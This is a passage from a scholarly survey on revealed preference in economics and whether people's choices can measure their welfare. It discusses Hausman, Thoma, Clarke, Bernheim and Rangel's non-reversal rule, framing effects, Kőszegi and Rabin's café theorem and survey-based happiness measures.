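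Hausman thinks the repair gives up much of what it was meant to protect. In a case he borrows from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. In Thoma's terms they have made different choices, because Vincent could have gone to Vesuvio and Tony thought he couldn't. Nobody could see this difference by watching them. To find out what Tony believed, the economist has to make assumptions about what he wanted. Thoma can reply that finding out what people believe is not the economist's job. That division of labour is reasonable, but an economist who accepts it is no longer working from choices alone.

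In a 2024 reply to the revival of revealed preference, the philosopher Lukas Beck questions the rule about which features to include. Sam's menu should mention that the paste is green only if the colour affects what he picks. The obvious reason it would affect his choice is that he cares about it, so Beck concludes that Thoma uses the same information about people's motives as her opponents do, under another name. This is perhaps too quick, because an economist could find out that colour makes no difference by serving Sam pastes of several colours, without a view about why. Beck's point is stronger for choices that nobody can stage repeatedly, where the economist has to guess what would have changed the person's mind by imagining what the person cares about.

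The argument from belief therefore refutes the view that we can infer people's preferences from their choices alone, but not a definition of preference that takes beliefs as given.

The argument from games has a similar limit. Thoma allows preferences to consist in what someone *would* choose, so she can say that Tom prefers dal to curry because he would take it if he had both in front of him. She needs this allowance because people can have preferences between things they have never had to choose between. Hausman, for example, has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring the toast required having chosen it, he would not prefer it. If it required only never having chosen the flakes when both were available, he would prefer each to the other. A claim about what he would choose, however, is a prediction. Hausman argues that the prediction is true because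 he is now disposed to take the toast if he believed he could have either, and that this disposition is itself a preference in his own, mental sense.

The two sides are now close. Hausman has also accepted Guala's argument that if preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, then committees, other animals and robots can have them. He therefore now offers his mental account only for human preferences. He and Thoma still disagree about whether preferences explain choices. If "Ruth prefers coffee" means only that she picks it, then saying that she picked coffee because she preferred it doesn't explain her choice.

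Beck illustrates this with a rule from the standard theory of choice under risk. If Ruth prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Suppose someone jogs her arm and she picks up the tea. She will still want the toss for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee hasn't changed. If her first choice determined the second, she would now want the toss for tea. So when economists say that one preference determines another, by "preference" they must mean something that lies behind both choices.

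### Clarke's narrower defence

Clarke makes a more modest claim than Thoma. He accepts that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice, but argues that when economists use a model that mentions preferences, they commit themselves only to hypotheses about choices. A physicist who treats a slope as frictionless believes only that its friction is too small to matter. In the same way, Clarke holds, an economist who models Eve as preferring lobster to steak need only believe that she would choose the lobster.

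He imagines researchers at Coca-Cola who spend a year offering people different bundles of drinks. They find that each person chooses as if to maximize

a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(y),

where x is the number of cans of Coke, y is the number of cans of Pepsi, and a is a number that varies from person to person. For Conor, a is two thirds, and for Rose it is a quarter. If they choose between eight Cokes with one Pepsi and three of each, Conor takes the first bundle and Rose the second. The firm's chief economist wants to know how a varies across the whole country, but a year-long experiment on a thousand people would cost too much. Then the researchers discover that the response of people's skin when they drink a Coke predicts their a very well, so she tests the thousand that way.

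Her model is entirely about what people would choose, but she has tested it with measurements of their skin. Clarke uses the case to argue that economists can restrict what their models are about to choices without restricting what counts as evidence for them. Gul and Pesendorfer treat these two restrictions as one. Clarke keeps a version of the meaning claim for models and gives up the method claim.

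He also explains what the shorthand would accomplish. Adam's preferences vary with his mood, and he compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and takes no pleasure in buying or owning. He really wants to rent films. A model in which he has a stable and fairly strong preference for kitchenware is wrong about his mind, but it may predict his monthly spending well, including how a tax would change it. An economist who wants to know the effect of the tax therefore has good reason to use the model. A psychologist who says that Adam doesn't really want the pans is right, but that isn't a fault in a model of spending.

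Beck thinks economists lose something if they stop there. He borrows Guala's case of two neighbours who give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen, but expects nobody else to pay. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Clarke's shorthand can distinguish them, because Tony would contribute if he expected the others to and Vince would not. But suppose we know only that neither has paid and that Tony seems sorry about it. We rightly take his regret as a sign that he would pay if others did. Beck argues that this inference makes sense if the regret and the choice both come from what Tony wants, and that someone who thinks preferences are only patterns of choice has no plain explanation of the connection.

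Beck also denies that Thoma's closed box requires her definition. Economists could identify a preference by its role in producing choices, whatever in the brain fills that role. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a view of this kind. It is as neutral about psychology as Thoma's, and under it preferences can still explain what people do. This seems a good reason not to adopt her definition, though it doesn't show that an economist who only wants to forecast spending is wrong to adopt it.

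None of this supports using choice as the standard of welfare. Clarke expressly leaves aside both economics as a guide to policy and Hausman's argument from belief. His own example shows why the restriction matters. The model that best predicts Adam's spending ranks pans above films, and anyone who treats that ranking as a measure of welfare will conclude that Adam benefits from his compulsion. The more freely economists choose "preferences" to fit behaviour, the less reason they have to think that satisfying them benefits anyone.

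### When preferences are evidence of welfare

A person's preference ranking does not by itself measure their welfare, even when an economist has inferred it correctly with full knowledge of the person's beliefs. Hausman and McPherson (2009) use this point in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* to criticize the usual justification of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total people would pay for a project with its cost. The method promotes welfare only if willingness to pay shows what people prefer and getting what they prefer makes them better off. Hausman and McPherson argue that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

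Suppose a plan to clean a river costs £60. Ruth would pay £30 because she thinks people owe it to the otters, though she will never go near the river herself. Tom would pay £20 because he wrongly believes that the river gives him headaches. Meera, who swims there every week and knows how dirty it is, would pay £25. The total is £75, so the plan passes. But only Meera's £25 is good evidence that one of the three will be better off. The council may still have excellent reasons to clean the river, such as protecting the otters, but it can't justify the plan by claiming that it brings these people £75 worth of welfare.

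Hausman and McPherson still treat preferences as evidence. When people are judging what is best for themselves, are well informed and judge well, their preferences indicate what will benefit them. These three conditions are separate. Ruth fails the first and Tom the second. The man who is so afraid of odd numbers that he takes $2 rather than $1,001 is choosing for himself and knows exactly what each option is, but he judges badly. Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason for policies to give people what they prefer is that their preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them, and that there is little reason to do so when they are not.

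Economists can keep much of their practice on these terms. Ruth has bought bread and milk for years and shops only to please herself, so her receipts remain good evidence that a higher bread price has hurt her. Analysts can still add up willingness to pay where the conditions roughly hold. They also do not have to settle what welfare is. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* explains that officials may want to stay neutral between philosophical theories of well-being, and Hausman holds that preferences can be evidence of well-being "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts".

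This neutrality has limits, though, because the strength of Ruth's choice as evidence depends on what welfare is. Her weekly pasty is strong evidence if welfare is enjoyment, because she knows by now what she enjoys, but much weaker evidence if welfare consists largely in health. An official who refuses to choose between the theories can rely on her preference only where she is a good judge of her welfare under both.

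Economists have to give up the rule that whatever Ruth would choose is better for her. Her purchases become evidence that other evidence can outweigh, and someone has to check whether the three conditions hold. That means asking about her motives and beliefs, which Gul and Pesendorfer wanted economists to leave alone. It also means deciding whose beliefs are false. Few people will mind if an analyst discounts Tom's theory about his headaches, but many would object if the analyst discounted purchases that people make for religious reasons.

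Philosophers who want a closer tie between preference and welfare can correct the preferences instead. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the view that satisfying a person's *informed* preferences constitutes welfare and isn't just evidence of it. This view excludes Tom's offer, since he would offer nothing if he knew the cause of his headaches, but it doesn't by itself exclude Ruth's £30, because she knows all about the otters. To exclude that, the theory must also leave out preferences that are not about her own life, and that line is hard to draw because people's own lives include their causes and their families.

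The evidential view has its own difficulty. People trust a thermometer because they have compared it with other signs of heat. Likewise, to show that the preferences of informed and self-interested people are reliable evidence of welfare, someone has to compare them with other signs of how well those people's lives are going. But if those signs are good enough to test preferences against, they are themselves evidence of welfare, and an economist who accepts them as a test has no obvious reason to measure welfare by choices alone.

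## Behavioural welfare economics and the choices it sets aside

If a person's choices are only evidence of her welfare, someone has to weigh them against other evidence, and many economists are reluctant to do this. Some behavioural economists have looked for a middle position. They keep choice as the standard of welfare, so only a person's own choices can show that one thing is better for her than another, but they don't defer to every choice she makes.

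Suppose Ruth's employer gives her a form with three options. Option a puts 3 per cent of her salary into a pension, and option b pays her the whole salary now. Option c puts 3 per cent into a pension that holds the same shares as the one in option a but charges twice the fees. The employer has already ticked one box. If a or b is ticked, Ruth leaves it, so she saves in the first case and saves nothing in the second. If c is ticked, she crosses it out and ticks a.

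Ruth chooses a over b with one form and b over a with another, so the choice standard gives conflicting answers. The tick is a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation that changes what people choose without changing the options. These effects can be large. Bernheim cites studies of American workplace pensions in which raising the default contribution, for example from nothing to 3 per cent of pay, changed saving far more than conventional policies such as taxes on capital income did.

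### Ranking only what never reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a rule for such cases. Option x is better for a person than y if, under any frame, she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the employer also tries shorter forms, and Ruth responds as follows.

| Options on the form | Box already ticked | Ruth ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a |
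| a, b, c | b | b |
| a, b, c | c | a |
| a, b | a | a |
| a, b | b | b |
| a, c | either | a |
| b, c | either | b |

Ruth never ends up with c when the form offers a or b, so the rule ranks both above c. When both a and b are available, she sometimes takes a and sometimes b, so the rule leaves those two unranked. An economist can tell the employer that moving Ruth from c to a or b would make her better off, but can't say whether moving her from a to b would.

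Unranked options need not be equally good. If a and b were equally good, adding £5 to b would make b better. But Ruth might well still leave the tick at a, and the two options would remain unranked.

The ranking can have gaps, but it cannot be circular. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x. Ruth could not take any of the three when offered them all, because she never takes an option when one ranked above it is available. But she has to take something. Border's chooser picks x over y, y over z, and z over x when offered two at a time. If she picks x when all three are on offer, the rule ranks x above y and y above z, but leaves x and z unranked against each other. An adviser who follows the rule therefore can't lead anyone through a series of supposed improvements back to where they started.

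The rule also never implies that Ruth could have done better than what she chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules with this property, theirs ranks the most pairs. If another rule ranks x above y and theirs does not, then in some situation Ruth chooses y when x is available, and the other rule implies that she could have done better.

When people put prices on things, the rule gives a range of values. Bernheim imagines a man with two football tickets who would sell them for $50 under some frames but hold out for up to $60 under others. Using the tickets is then worth between $50 and $60 to him. A scheme that got him the tickets would clearly benefit him if it cost him less than $50 and clearly harm him if it cost more than $60, but between those figures the economist cannot say whether it would benefit or harm him.

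Such a range can be narrow even when people's choices vary a lot. Bernheim and two colleagues looked for the best default contribution to a workplace pension. Employees stay with the default as if changing it were extremely costly, but most explanations of this behaviour imply that under some other frame they would act as if changing it cost almost nothing. The best default still depended surprisingly little on which frame counts, because only people who opt out bear the cost of doing so, and these are mostly people who act as if the cost is low.

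### Too many frames

Every new frame is another chance for a reversal. Adding frames can therefore remove comparisons from the ranking but never add any.

Suppose Tom values any money he will get after today at half its amount. He can have £11 on Monday, £21 on Tuesday, £41 on Wednesday or £80 on Thursday. If he has to commit on Monday, he chooses the £80, which he values at £40. Now suppose he decides each day whether to take that day's money or wait. On Wednesday he would take the £41, because he would value the next day's £80 at only £40. On Tuesday he would foresee this and take the £21, because he would value Wednesday's £41 at only £20.50. On Monday he foresees that waiting would get him Tuesday's £21, which he values at only £10.50, so he takes the £11.

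The four options are the same either way, and only the timing of the decision differs. But Tom has now taken £11 when £80 was available, so the rule can no longer rank the £80 above the £11.

Longer waits make the problem much worse. Bernheim and Rangel work out what their rule implies for people like Tom when every way of staging a decision counts. Suppose someone far more patient than Tom values anything after today at 95 per cent of its worth and doesn't otherwise discount the future. If he can reconsider every day, the 5 per cent cut can apply 365 times over a year. Bernheim and Rangel's formula then ranks a reward a year away above one today only if it is worth more than a hundred million times as much. They accept that the rule may therefore be useful for studying procrastination but not retirement. They also note that the rule would rank nothing if consumption and utility had no limits.

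An economist could avoid these reversals by treating "£80 chosen on Monday" and "£80 chosen day by day" as different options. But then Tom's choices would give no guidance to anyone deciding for him. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of the choice would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it for Tom, so its colour is part of the option. The moment when Tom chooses does not carry over to someone else's decision, so it is part of the frame.

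This test gives an odd result for Sen's polite guest, Tom. He refuses the last apple because he thinks taking it would be greedy, but he wouldn't be taking it if his host put it on his plate. Under this test, his taking it himself is part of the frame. He refuses an apple when only one is left and takes one when two are left, so the rule leaves having an apple and having nothing unranked, though anyone who knew why he refused would expect him to be glad of the apple.

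An economist has to disregard some choices to recover lost comparisons. If there were a good reason to disregard every form on which the employer had ticked b, Ruth would end up with a whenever it was available on the remaining forms, and the rule would rank a above b and b above c.

Asking people which of their own choices to disregard does not settle which ones should count. Tom has to answer at some particular time. If he answers on Monday, he is at a distance from the later temptations, and whether that distance helps or hinders his judgement is what is in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is itself another choice. Giving it priority needs a justification, and appealing to a further choice would only raise the same problem again.

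They also consider keeping only choices that are consistent with each other. For Tom, this could mean dropping the decisions he makes day by day and counting those he makes all at once. The £80 would then rank above the £11 again, but not above the £41, which he would still take if he first had to choose on Wednesday. Consistency is a weak reason for dropping choices because, as they admit, dropping enough of them will always make the rest consistent. A better reason would be that the person had the facts wrong.

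### The tourist in London

American visitors to Britain are often injured because they look only left before stepping into the road, although traffic comes from the right. If one of them stepped in front of a bus, anyone nearby would pull him back, and he would thank them. Bernheim and Rangel have used this example since 2004, and in his 2016 paper Bernheim asks how an economist can justify calling the step a mistake.

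Most studies implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim warns that this is circular, because economists infer those preferences from the choices that are left once the mistakes are removed. An economist who assumes that the tourist wanted to live will discard his step into the road as a mistake, and the remaining choices will then support that assumption. If the economist instead accepts the step as a valid choice, she will conclude that the tourist wanted to be hit, which in turn justifies accepting the step.

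Bernheim's own definition of a mistaken choice has two conditions, neither of which mentions preferences. First, the person's understanding of the options or their consequences conflicts with information he has. Bernheim calls this *characterization failure*. Second, he would choose a different available option in a setting where he understood the situation. The tourist meets both conditions, because he knows that British traffic comes from the right but acts as if the road is clear, and he waits for the bus to pass when he looks both ways.

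The second condition is necessary because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. In another of Bernheim's examples, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the pears as bananas and takes the yellow box. If she would still take it after looking inside, her false belief did no harm, but if she would switch to the red box, her first choice was a mistake.

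Regret alone does not establish a mistake. If she opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may simply have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to let the later judgement overrule the earlier one. If she says she thought the box held bananas, she identifies the error. An economist could also have found this error by asking her beforehand what was in the boxes.

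The 2016 version of the theory therefore has two steps. An economist first identifies the choices that merit deference, then applies the 2008 rule to those alone. Quizzes, eye-tracking and people's own explanations can help with the first step, but only choices count in the second. Bernheim proves that the 2008 rule is the only one that meets three conditions in the second step. Its rankings must not be circular, it must respect any choice that never reverses, and it must not treat a choice that survived the first step as a mistake. The reason for the last condition is that an economist who can show that a choice was a mistake should already have removed it.

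The choices that remain don't have to be consistent, so an economist who finds a reversal need not declare one side of it mistaken. Bernheim thinks others have done so too readily. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price labels include sales tax than when the tax is added at the till, and they treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistaken. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that a label with the tax on it may make people think about handing money to the government, and so weigh the purchase differently. Without evidence that shoppers forgot the tax when they chose, he would count both sets of purchases and accept the ambiguity.

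### Who may strike a choice from the record

Gul and Pesendorfer's position implies that setting aside some of a person's choices lets the economist overrule that person. They wanted any claim about a smoker's welfare to be one the smoker could refute by choosing differently. An economist who decides which choices count can discard those that would refute his claims. His grounds for discarding them will also be non-choice evidence, which Gul and Pesendorfer exclude.

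Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a part of the brain that learns which cues predict a reward. They conclude that the choices an addict makes near those cues, such as when others around him are using the drug, rest on faulty information. They argue that economists should instead judge his welfare by choices he makes away from the cues, such as those he makes at home or commits to in advance.

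They can reply that the analyst is still selecting from the addict's own choices. He cannot substitute his own preferences, and he has to accept whatever the remaining choices agree on. Bernheim adds a safeguard. Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist claims that he really prefers it but orders other things out of habit. Bernheim rejects the claim if no setting can be found in which the man orders salad.

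These limits still leave the analyst some discretion over what counts as misunderstanding. That discretion is harmless in the tourist's case, because he would agree that he was wrong about the road, but it is more troubling when the person knows the facts. Bernheim accepts "I just wasn't thinking about consequences" as a sign that the tourist made a mistake. A smoker who can recite the risks of smoking might say the same about his last cigarette. The risks may have slipped his mind, or he may give little weight to illness in old age. Bernheim lets an analyst correct the first but not the second, and it may be impossible to tell them apart. Bernheim and Rangel suggest labelling doubtful choices as provisionally suspect and showing readers how the verdict changes when those choices are counted, which seems sensible.

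The tourist is also a problem for Gul and Pesendorfer. If every choice counts as evidence of welfare, his step into the road shows that he was better off taking it. They could describe his options as he saw them, as Thoma proposes, so that the option he chose was crossing an empty road. But then they too would need to know what he believed.

### Preferences that fit are not yet welfare

Many behavioural economists try to do more than remove mistakes. They assume that people have stable preferences which some bias distorts when they choose, and they use a model of the bias to infer those preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that there is a consistent inner preference to recover. An economist who asks what Ruth would choose about her pension if the tick did not influence her assumes that the question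 has an answer.

Bernheim largely shares this doubt, because he thinks people weigh the sides of an experience against each other only when they have to. The tick may lead Ruth to think more about her old age or about this month's rent. If so, both decisions express her judgement, and neither distorts the other. So the denial counts against economists who claim to have recovered her true preference, but not against a rule that leaves a and b unranked.

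Even if people have such preferences, choices may not reveal them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, makes this argument with a formula inspired by Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model. If a person chooses x from a menu, her well-being is

f(x) − α[max g(y) − g(x)],

where the maximum is over everything on the menu. The function g measures how virtuous an option is, f measures how good it is for her apart from guilt, and α is how heavily guilt weighs. She feels guilty when she passes up the most virtuous option.

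Suppose Ruth wins £10 and can keep it or share it with a colleague. Sharing has a g of 1 and keeping a g of 0, α is 20, and f is 10 for keeping and 5 for sharing. She shares, because sharing gives her a well-being of 5 and keeping gives her 10 − 20 = −10. If somebody else decided that she should have the whole sum, she would have nothing to feel guilty about and her well-being would be 10. If the two values of f are swapped, she still shares, because sharing gives her 10 and keeping gives her 5 − 20 = −15. But being given the whole sum would now make her worse off, since her well-being would be only 5. Both versions imply the same choices, but she would benefit from being given the whole sum only in the first.

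Gul and Pesendorfer would look at Ruth's choices between menus, such as whether she chooses in advance to face a menu with keeping as the only option. Bernheim answers that she would still be responsible for the result, so she might feel just as guilty and refuse that menu. His answer works well for guilt but less well for burgers, because Ruth can book a restaurant in the morning, before any craving begins.

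Tom's choices between £10 on Friday and £15 a week later also fit conflicting accounts of his welfare. Bernheim lists six interpretations of the standard model of time-inconsistency, all of which imply the same choices. In one, Tom's true preferences are patient, but on Friday the prospect of immediate money misleads him, so he should wait for the £15. In another, he is truly impatient about every delay, but on Monday he worries too much about the distant future, so he should take the £10. In a third, Tom is a series of selves with conflicting interests, none of whom is mistaken. The temptation model, also on the list, gives Tom a single set of preferences that explains everything he does, but so do other models with different implications for his welfare. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a utility function only restates the choices it represents, so it cannot show which of those choices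 to respect.

### Consistently choosing the worse option

The rule leaves options unranked only when choices conflict. Dalton and Ghosal's *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (2011) gives an example of someone whose choices are consistent but bad for him. Drinking is worth 1 to him and being drunk is worth −2. Each evening he treats his state as something the drink won't affect. If he assumes he will be sober, drinking gives him 1 and abstaining 0. If he assumes he will be drunk, drinking gives him −1 and abstaining −2. So he always drinks and ends up drunk with −1, when he could have had 0 by staying sober. The rule still ranks drinking above abstaining. Dalton and Ghosal start from the premise that psychological states, which they equate with Bernheim and Rangel's frames, matter to welfare in their own right.

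Bernheim could call the drinker's choice a mistake, like the tourist's, because the drinker overlooks what drinking does to him. But this requires a setting in which the drinker recognises that effect and turns the drink down. If nobody can find one, Bernheim's test for the man who never orders salad is a reason not to call the drinking a mistake.

Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who always picks whatever makes her least happy. She is even harder to help, because she may know exactly what she is getting. Bernheim accepts that people can invent such cases. He presumes that if someone always chooses one thing over another, and nobody can get her to do otherwise without misleading, confusing or coercing her, she is better off with what she chooses. That seems reasonable for most purchases, but it is a presumption about how choice relates to well-being, which economists can't test by observing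 her choices.

Sen's objection also remains. By 2016, Bernheim was basing the theory on the premise that people seek to benefit themselves when they choose. He says that an imperfect notion of welfare can still be useful if it captures important aspects of well-being. But Ruth isn't trying to benefit herself when she gives £20 to the campaign against torture. If she gives it under every frame, the rule still ranks the donation above the dinner. An economist who excludes mistaken choices would have no reason to exclude this one, because Ruth has misunderstood nothing.

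## Is choice the only usable evidence about welfare?

Ruth's £20 looks the same on her bank statement whether she gives it from duty or for her own pleasure. An economist could ask her which it is. A defender of the choice standard will object that economists can observe only Ruth's choices, and that any other measure forces them to decide for themselves what matters in her life. These objections need separate answers, because a measure can be easy to observe and still be arbitrary.

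### What else economists can observe

Ruth's answer to a question is as observable, in the ordinary sense of the word, as her purchase. Gul and Pesendorfer doubted, more narrowly, that such observations measure anything that appears in an economic model. They wrote that Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec had no example of anyone using a brain scan to measure a quantity such as a person's degree of risk aversion. Camerer replied in *The case for mindful economics* that he and his co-authors had cited one.

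The example was *Neural Systems Responding to Degrees of Uncertainty in Human Decision-Making* (Hsu, Bhatt and colleagues, 2005), a study of how people bet when they don't know the odds. Suppose Ruth names a colour and wins if the next card from a deck of 20 matches it. If she knows the deck has ten red cards and ten black, the bet is *risky*. If she doesn't know the mixture, it is *ambiguous*. She can name either colour, so she might as well treat her chance as a half in both cases, but many people dislike the ambiguous bet more. Hsu and colleagues described this with a number γ. A person facing an ambiguous bet treats a probability p as if it were p raised to the power γ. If γ is 1, ambiguity makes no difference. If γ is 1.23, the person treats a half as about 0.43, and if it is 0.82, as about 0.57.

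Sixteen students chose between bets and sure sums of money in a brain scanner. According to Camerer, those who were less averse to ambiguity had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Extending this pattern to people with no activity there implied that their γ, which measures attitude to ambiguity, would be .85. Patients with damage to that region then faced similar choices, and their γ was .82.

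The match is less impressive than it sounds. Hsu and colleagues had only five such patients and had to pool 25 choices to get one estimate for the group. The patients were also playing for points, not money. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the five patients, the estimates averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so a prediction of 0.65 or 1.1 would have fitted about as well as 0.85. Hsu and colleagues put more weight on the contrast with seven patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain, whose γ was 1.23. The study answers Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that there was no example, but it doesn't show that a scan can measure ambiguity aversion to two decimal places.

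Other researchers soon linked brain activity to people's aversion to losses, their impatience and their bids for goods. In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues found that brain activity helped predict what people would buy, even after accounting for what they said about the products. Camerer describes the improvement in prediction as modest. Later studies conflict on whether the orbitofrontal cortex is more involved in ambiguous decisions than in risky ones, which weakens the basis for the .85 figure.

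*On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (Bernheim, 2008) takes a position between the two sides. An economist who wants to know how a tax changes average spending can usually study taxes and spending directly, and can treat differences between people's brains as noise. But sometimes the data are missing. Camerer's example is a new product, which nobody has yet been able to buy or refuse. A regulator deciding whether to allow it has to rely on other evidence.

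Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all this and still say that economics is about choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this view confuses a theory's evidence with its subject matter. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist who had only Ruth's receipts could still have a theory about what she wants. Inferring "there are only choices" from "we can observe only choices" requires assuming that whatever we cannot observe does not exist, and no other science accepts that assumption.

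Dietrich and List also see no reason to fix in advance what counts as evidence, since better instruments have repeatedly let scientists observe what earlier generations could only guess at. Their case does not depend on brain scans. They think beliefs and desires belong to a different level of explanation from neurons, so they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decision theory to neuroscience.

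Their argument is about how economics explains behaviour, and they set questions of welfare aside. It still removes one reason for the choice standard, the claim that there is nothing besides choice that a measure of welfare could misrepresent. It leaves open whether economists could learn everything they need to know about welfare from choices, properly used.

### The same choices with any welfare

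Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone could not reveal welfare, even if economists had unlimited records of them and people never made mistakes. People choose between options within a situation, whereas a policy usually changes the situation.

Suppose one café serves salad and soup and another serves only soup. Ruth chooses salad at the first café and has to eat soup at the second. We can represent these choices by giving salad a utility of 5 and soup a utility of 3, which makes her better off at the first café. Now add 4 to the utility of everything at the second café, perhaps because she finds it restful not to have to decide. Soup there now has a utility of 7, so she is better off at the second café. But her choices are the same, because salad still has a higher utility than soup at the first café and soup is still the only option at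 the second.

In general, if u(x, s) is the utility of option x in situation s, we can replace it with

u(x, s) + f(s),

where f(s) is any number that depends only on the situation. This raises or lowers all the options in a situation by the same amount, so every choice stays the same. Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem follows easily. Take any record of choices, and give each chosen option a utility of 1 and each rejected one a utility of 0. Then pick any situation you like and add 1 to everything in it. Ruth's choices still maximize her utility everywhere, but she now gets 2 in the situation you picked and 1 in all the others. Any pattern of choices is therefore consistent with any situation being the best one for her.

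Gul and Pesendorfer would want to let Ruth choose between the cafés. Kőszegi and Rabin answer with a deliberately absurd case of a person who would be happiest if a painful early death were unavoidable, but who hates dying when she could have eaten cake instead. She chooses cake whenever she can. Given a choice between having both options and having only death, she keeps both, because choosing only death would mean dying when she could have avoided it. Choices between menus of menus don't reveal what would make her happiest either, since she can still get the cake. We know that nobody is like this from common sense, not from her choices.

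Their more realistic cases have the same structure. A smoker might be happier if circumstances put him on a farm where nobody can smoke, but never go because he would feel humiliated booking himself in. In experiments on sharing money, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may not mind getting less than the stranger. Or they may mind a great deal but feel even worse about costing the stranger $15 out of envy, in which case they would be happier if someone gave them both $10 without offering a choice. A survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. People said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other side got more, even when their own share stayed the same.

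To rule out such cases, economists usually assume that an option is equally good for a person whichever menu it comes from. We relied on this assumption when we inferred from Ruth's receipts that more expensive bread had made her worse off. Her first purchase shows only that she was better off with that bundle than with the later one *at the first year's prices*. To conclude that the later bundle left her worse off, we also had to assume that the change in prices didn't affect her welfare in any other way. That is hard to doubt for bread and milk. Kőszegi and Rabin agree that the usual assumptions are often harmless, and they want economists to keep using choices. But they argue that these assumptions are claims about what makes people happy, which no choice can confirm.

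Defining welfare as choice avoids the theorem, but then Ruth's choices don't show that the first café is better for her in any other sense.

Assumptions about psychology can also help economists learn more from choices. Suppose that after a coin lands heads three times in a row, Ruth bets as if tails were more likely on the next toss. This is the gambler's fallacy, since earlier tosses don't affect the next one. After another run of three heads, she can choose between two bets. The first gives her four apples if the next toss is heads and four oranges if it is tails. The second gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She chooses the first, even though it gives her less fruit. If she expects tails, the obvious explanation is that she likes oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted that she understood the odds would have to suppose that a run of heads makes her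 want less fruit.

### When choosing is part of the experience

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) tried to measure what choices leave out, focusing on guilt, pride, anxiety and other feelings that come from making a decision oneself. Such guilt could make Ruth's decision to share her £10 a poor guide for anyone deciding on her behalf.

In an online experiment, participants divided money between themselves and another person. In other rounds, a computer chose the division, or participants could quietly avoid the decision. The researchers asked participants what feelings they expected each outcome to produce, and estimated how much weight they gave each feeling from the choices they made when dividing the money. The researchers then used these weights to compare the same division when a participant chose it and when the computer did.

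By this measure, participants were better off with any division when the computer chose it and didn't reveal the alternative. The difference was larger for unequal divisions than for fair ones. An economist who relied on choices alone would therefore overstate the gain from a fair division over an unequal one, and could even rank the two wrongly. Asking people whether they wanted to avoid the decision didn't solve the problem, because opting out itself affected how they felt.

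The method also assumes that weights from decisions people made themselves apply to outcomes the computer gave them. Bernheim and colleagues found that the link between feelings and choices was stable across different kinds of decision, which is encouraging, but nobody can check this when the computer decides, because the participant makes no choice. It still seems more plausible to me that guilt matters equally in both cases than that people feel no guilt about their choices, which is roughly what the usual approach requires.

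### Is choice less arbitrary than a survey?

Economists who use what people say about their feelings have to decide what to ask and how to interpret the answers. Suppose Ruth pays £50 a month more to live on a quieter street. On a scale from one to seven, she rates her happiness at 4 before the move, 6 just after it and 4 a year later. These ratings alone don't show that the quiet has stopped doing her any good.

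Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, offer another interpretation. They point out that people's happiness tends to return towards its old level after a lasting change in their lives, which is known as *adaptation*. They propose that happiness has two parts, a brief elation at good news about one's life and a longer-lasting mood. Ruth's 6 would then show that the move was good news by her own standards, and her later 4 would show only that it was no longer news. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in feeling happy could reply that she is now paying £50 a month for nothing. We can't tell from her answers which view is right.

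She may also have started using the scale differently. After a year of quiet, she might give a 4 to a day she would once have called a 5, so her answers could stay the same even though her life has improved. Tom might call the same day a 6. If the interviewer had asked how satisfied she was with her life as a whole, she might have thought about her career and hardly considered the street. Kimball and Willis say that people find it easy to report how they feel now and extremely hard to judge a whole life.

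Even if people report their feelings accurately, a measure of welfare has to combine those reports, because a person can feel proud and tired on the same evening, and content one week and worried the next. Bernheim and colleagues object that relying on a single word such as "happiness" makes the weights depend on how each person understands the word, which they consider arbitrary. They use people's choices to find the weights instead.

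An economist who uses Ruth's rent to value the quiet also has several decisions to make, although the rent looks more solid than any of this. If she signed the lease after a sleepless night and then hesitated over renewing it, he has to decide which choice counts. If she would have refused the flat had the agent quoted the rent by the year, he has to decide whether either way of quoting it deserves priority, as with the ticked box on her pension form. He also has to decide what she turned down. If the cheaper flat was next door to a former boyfriend, she was not paying the £50 only for quiet. The example of Sen's polite guest involved the same difficulty in defining the options.

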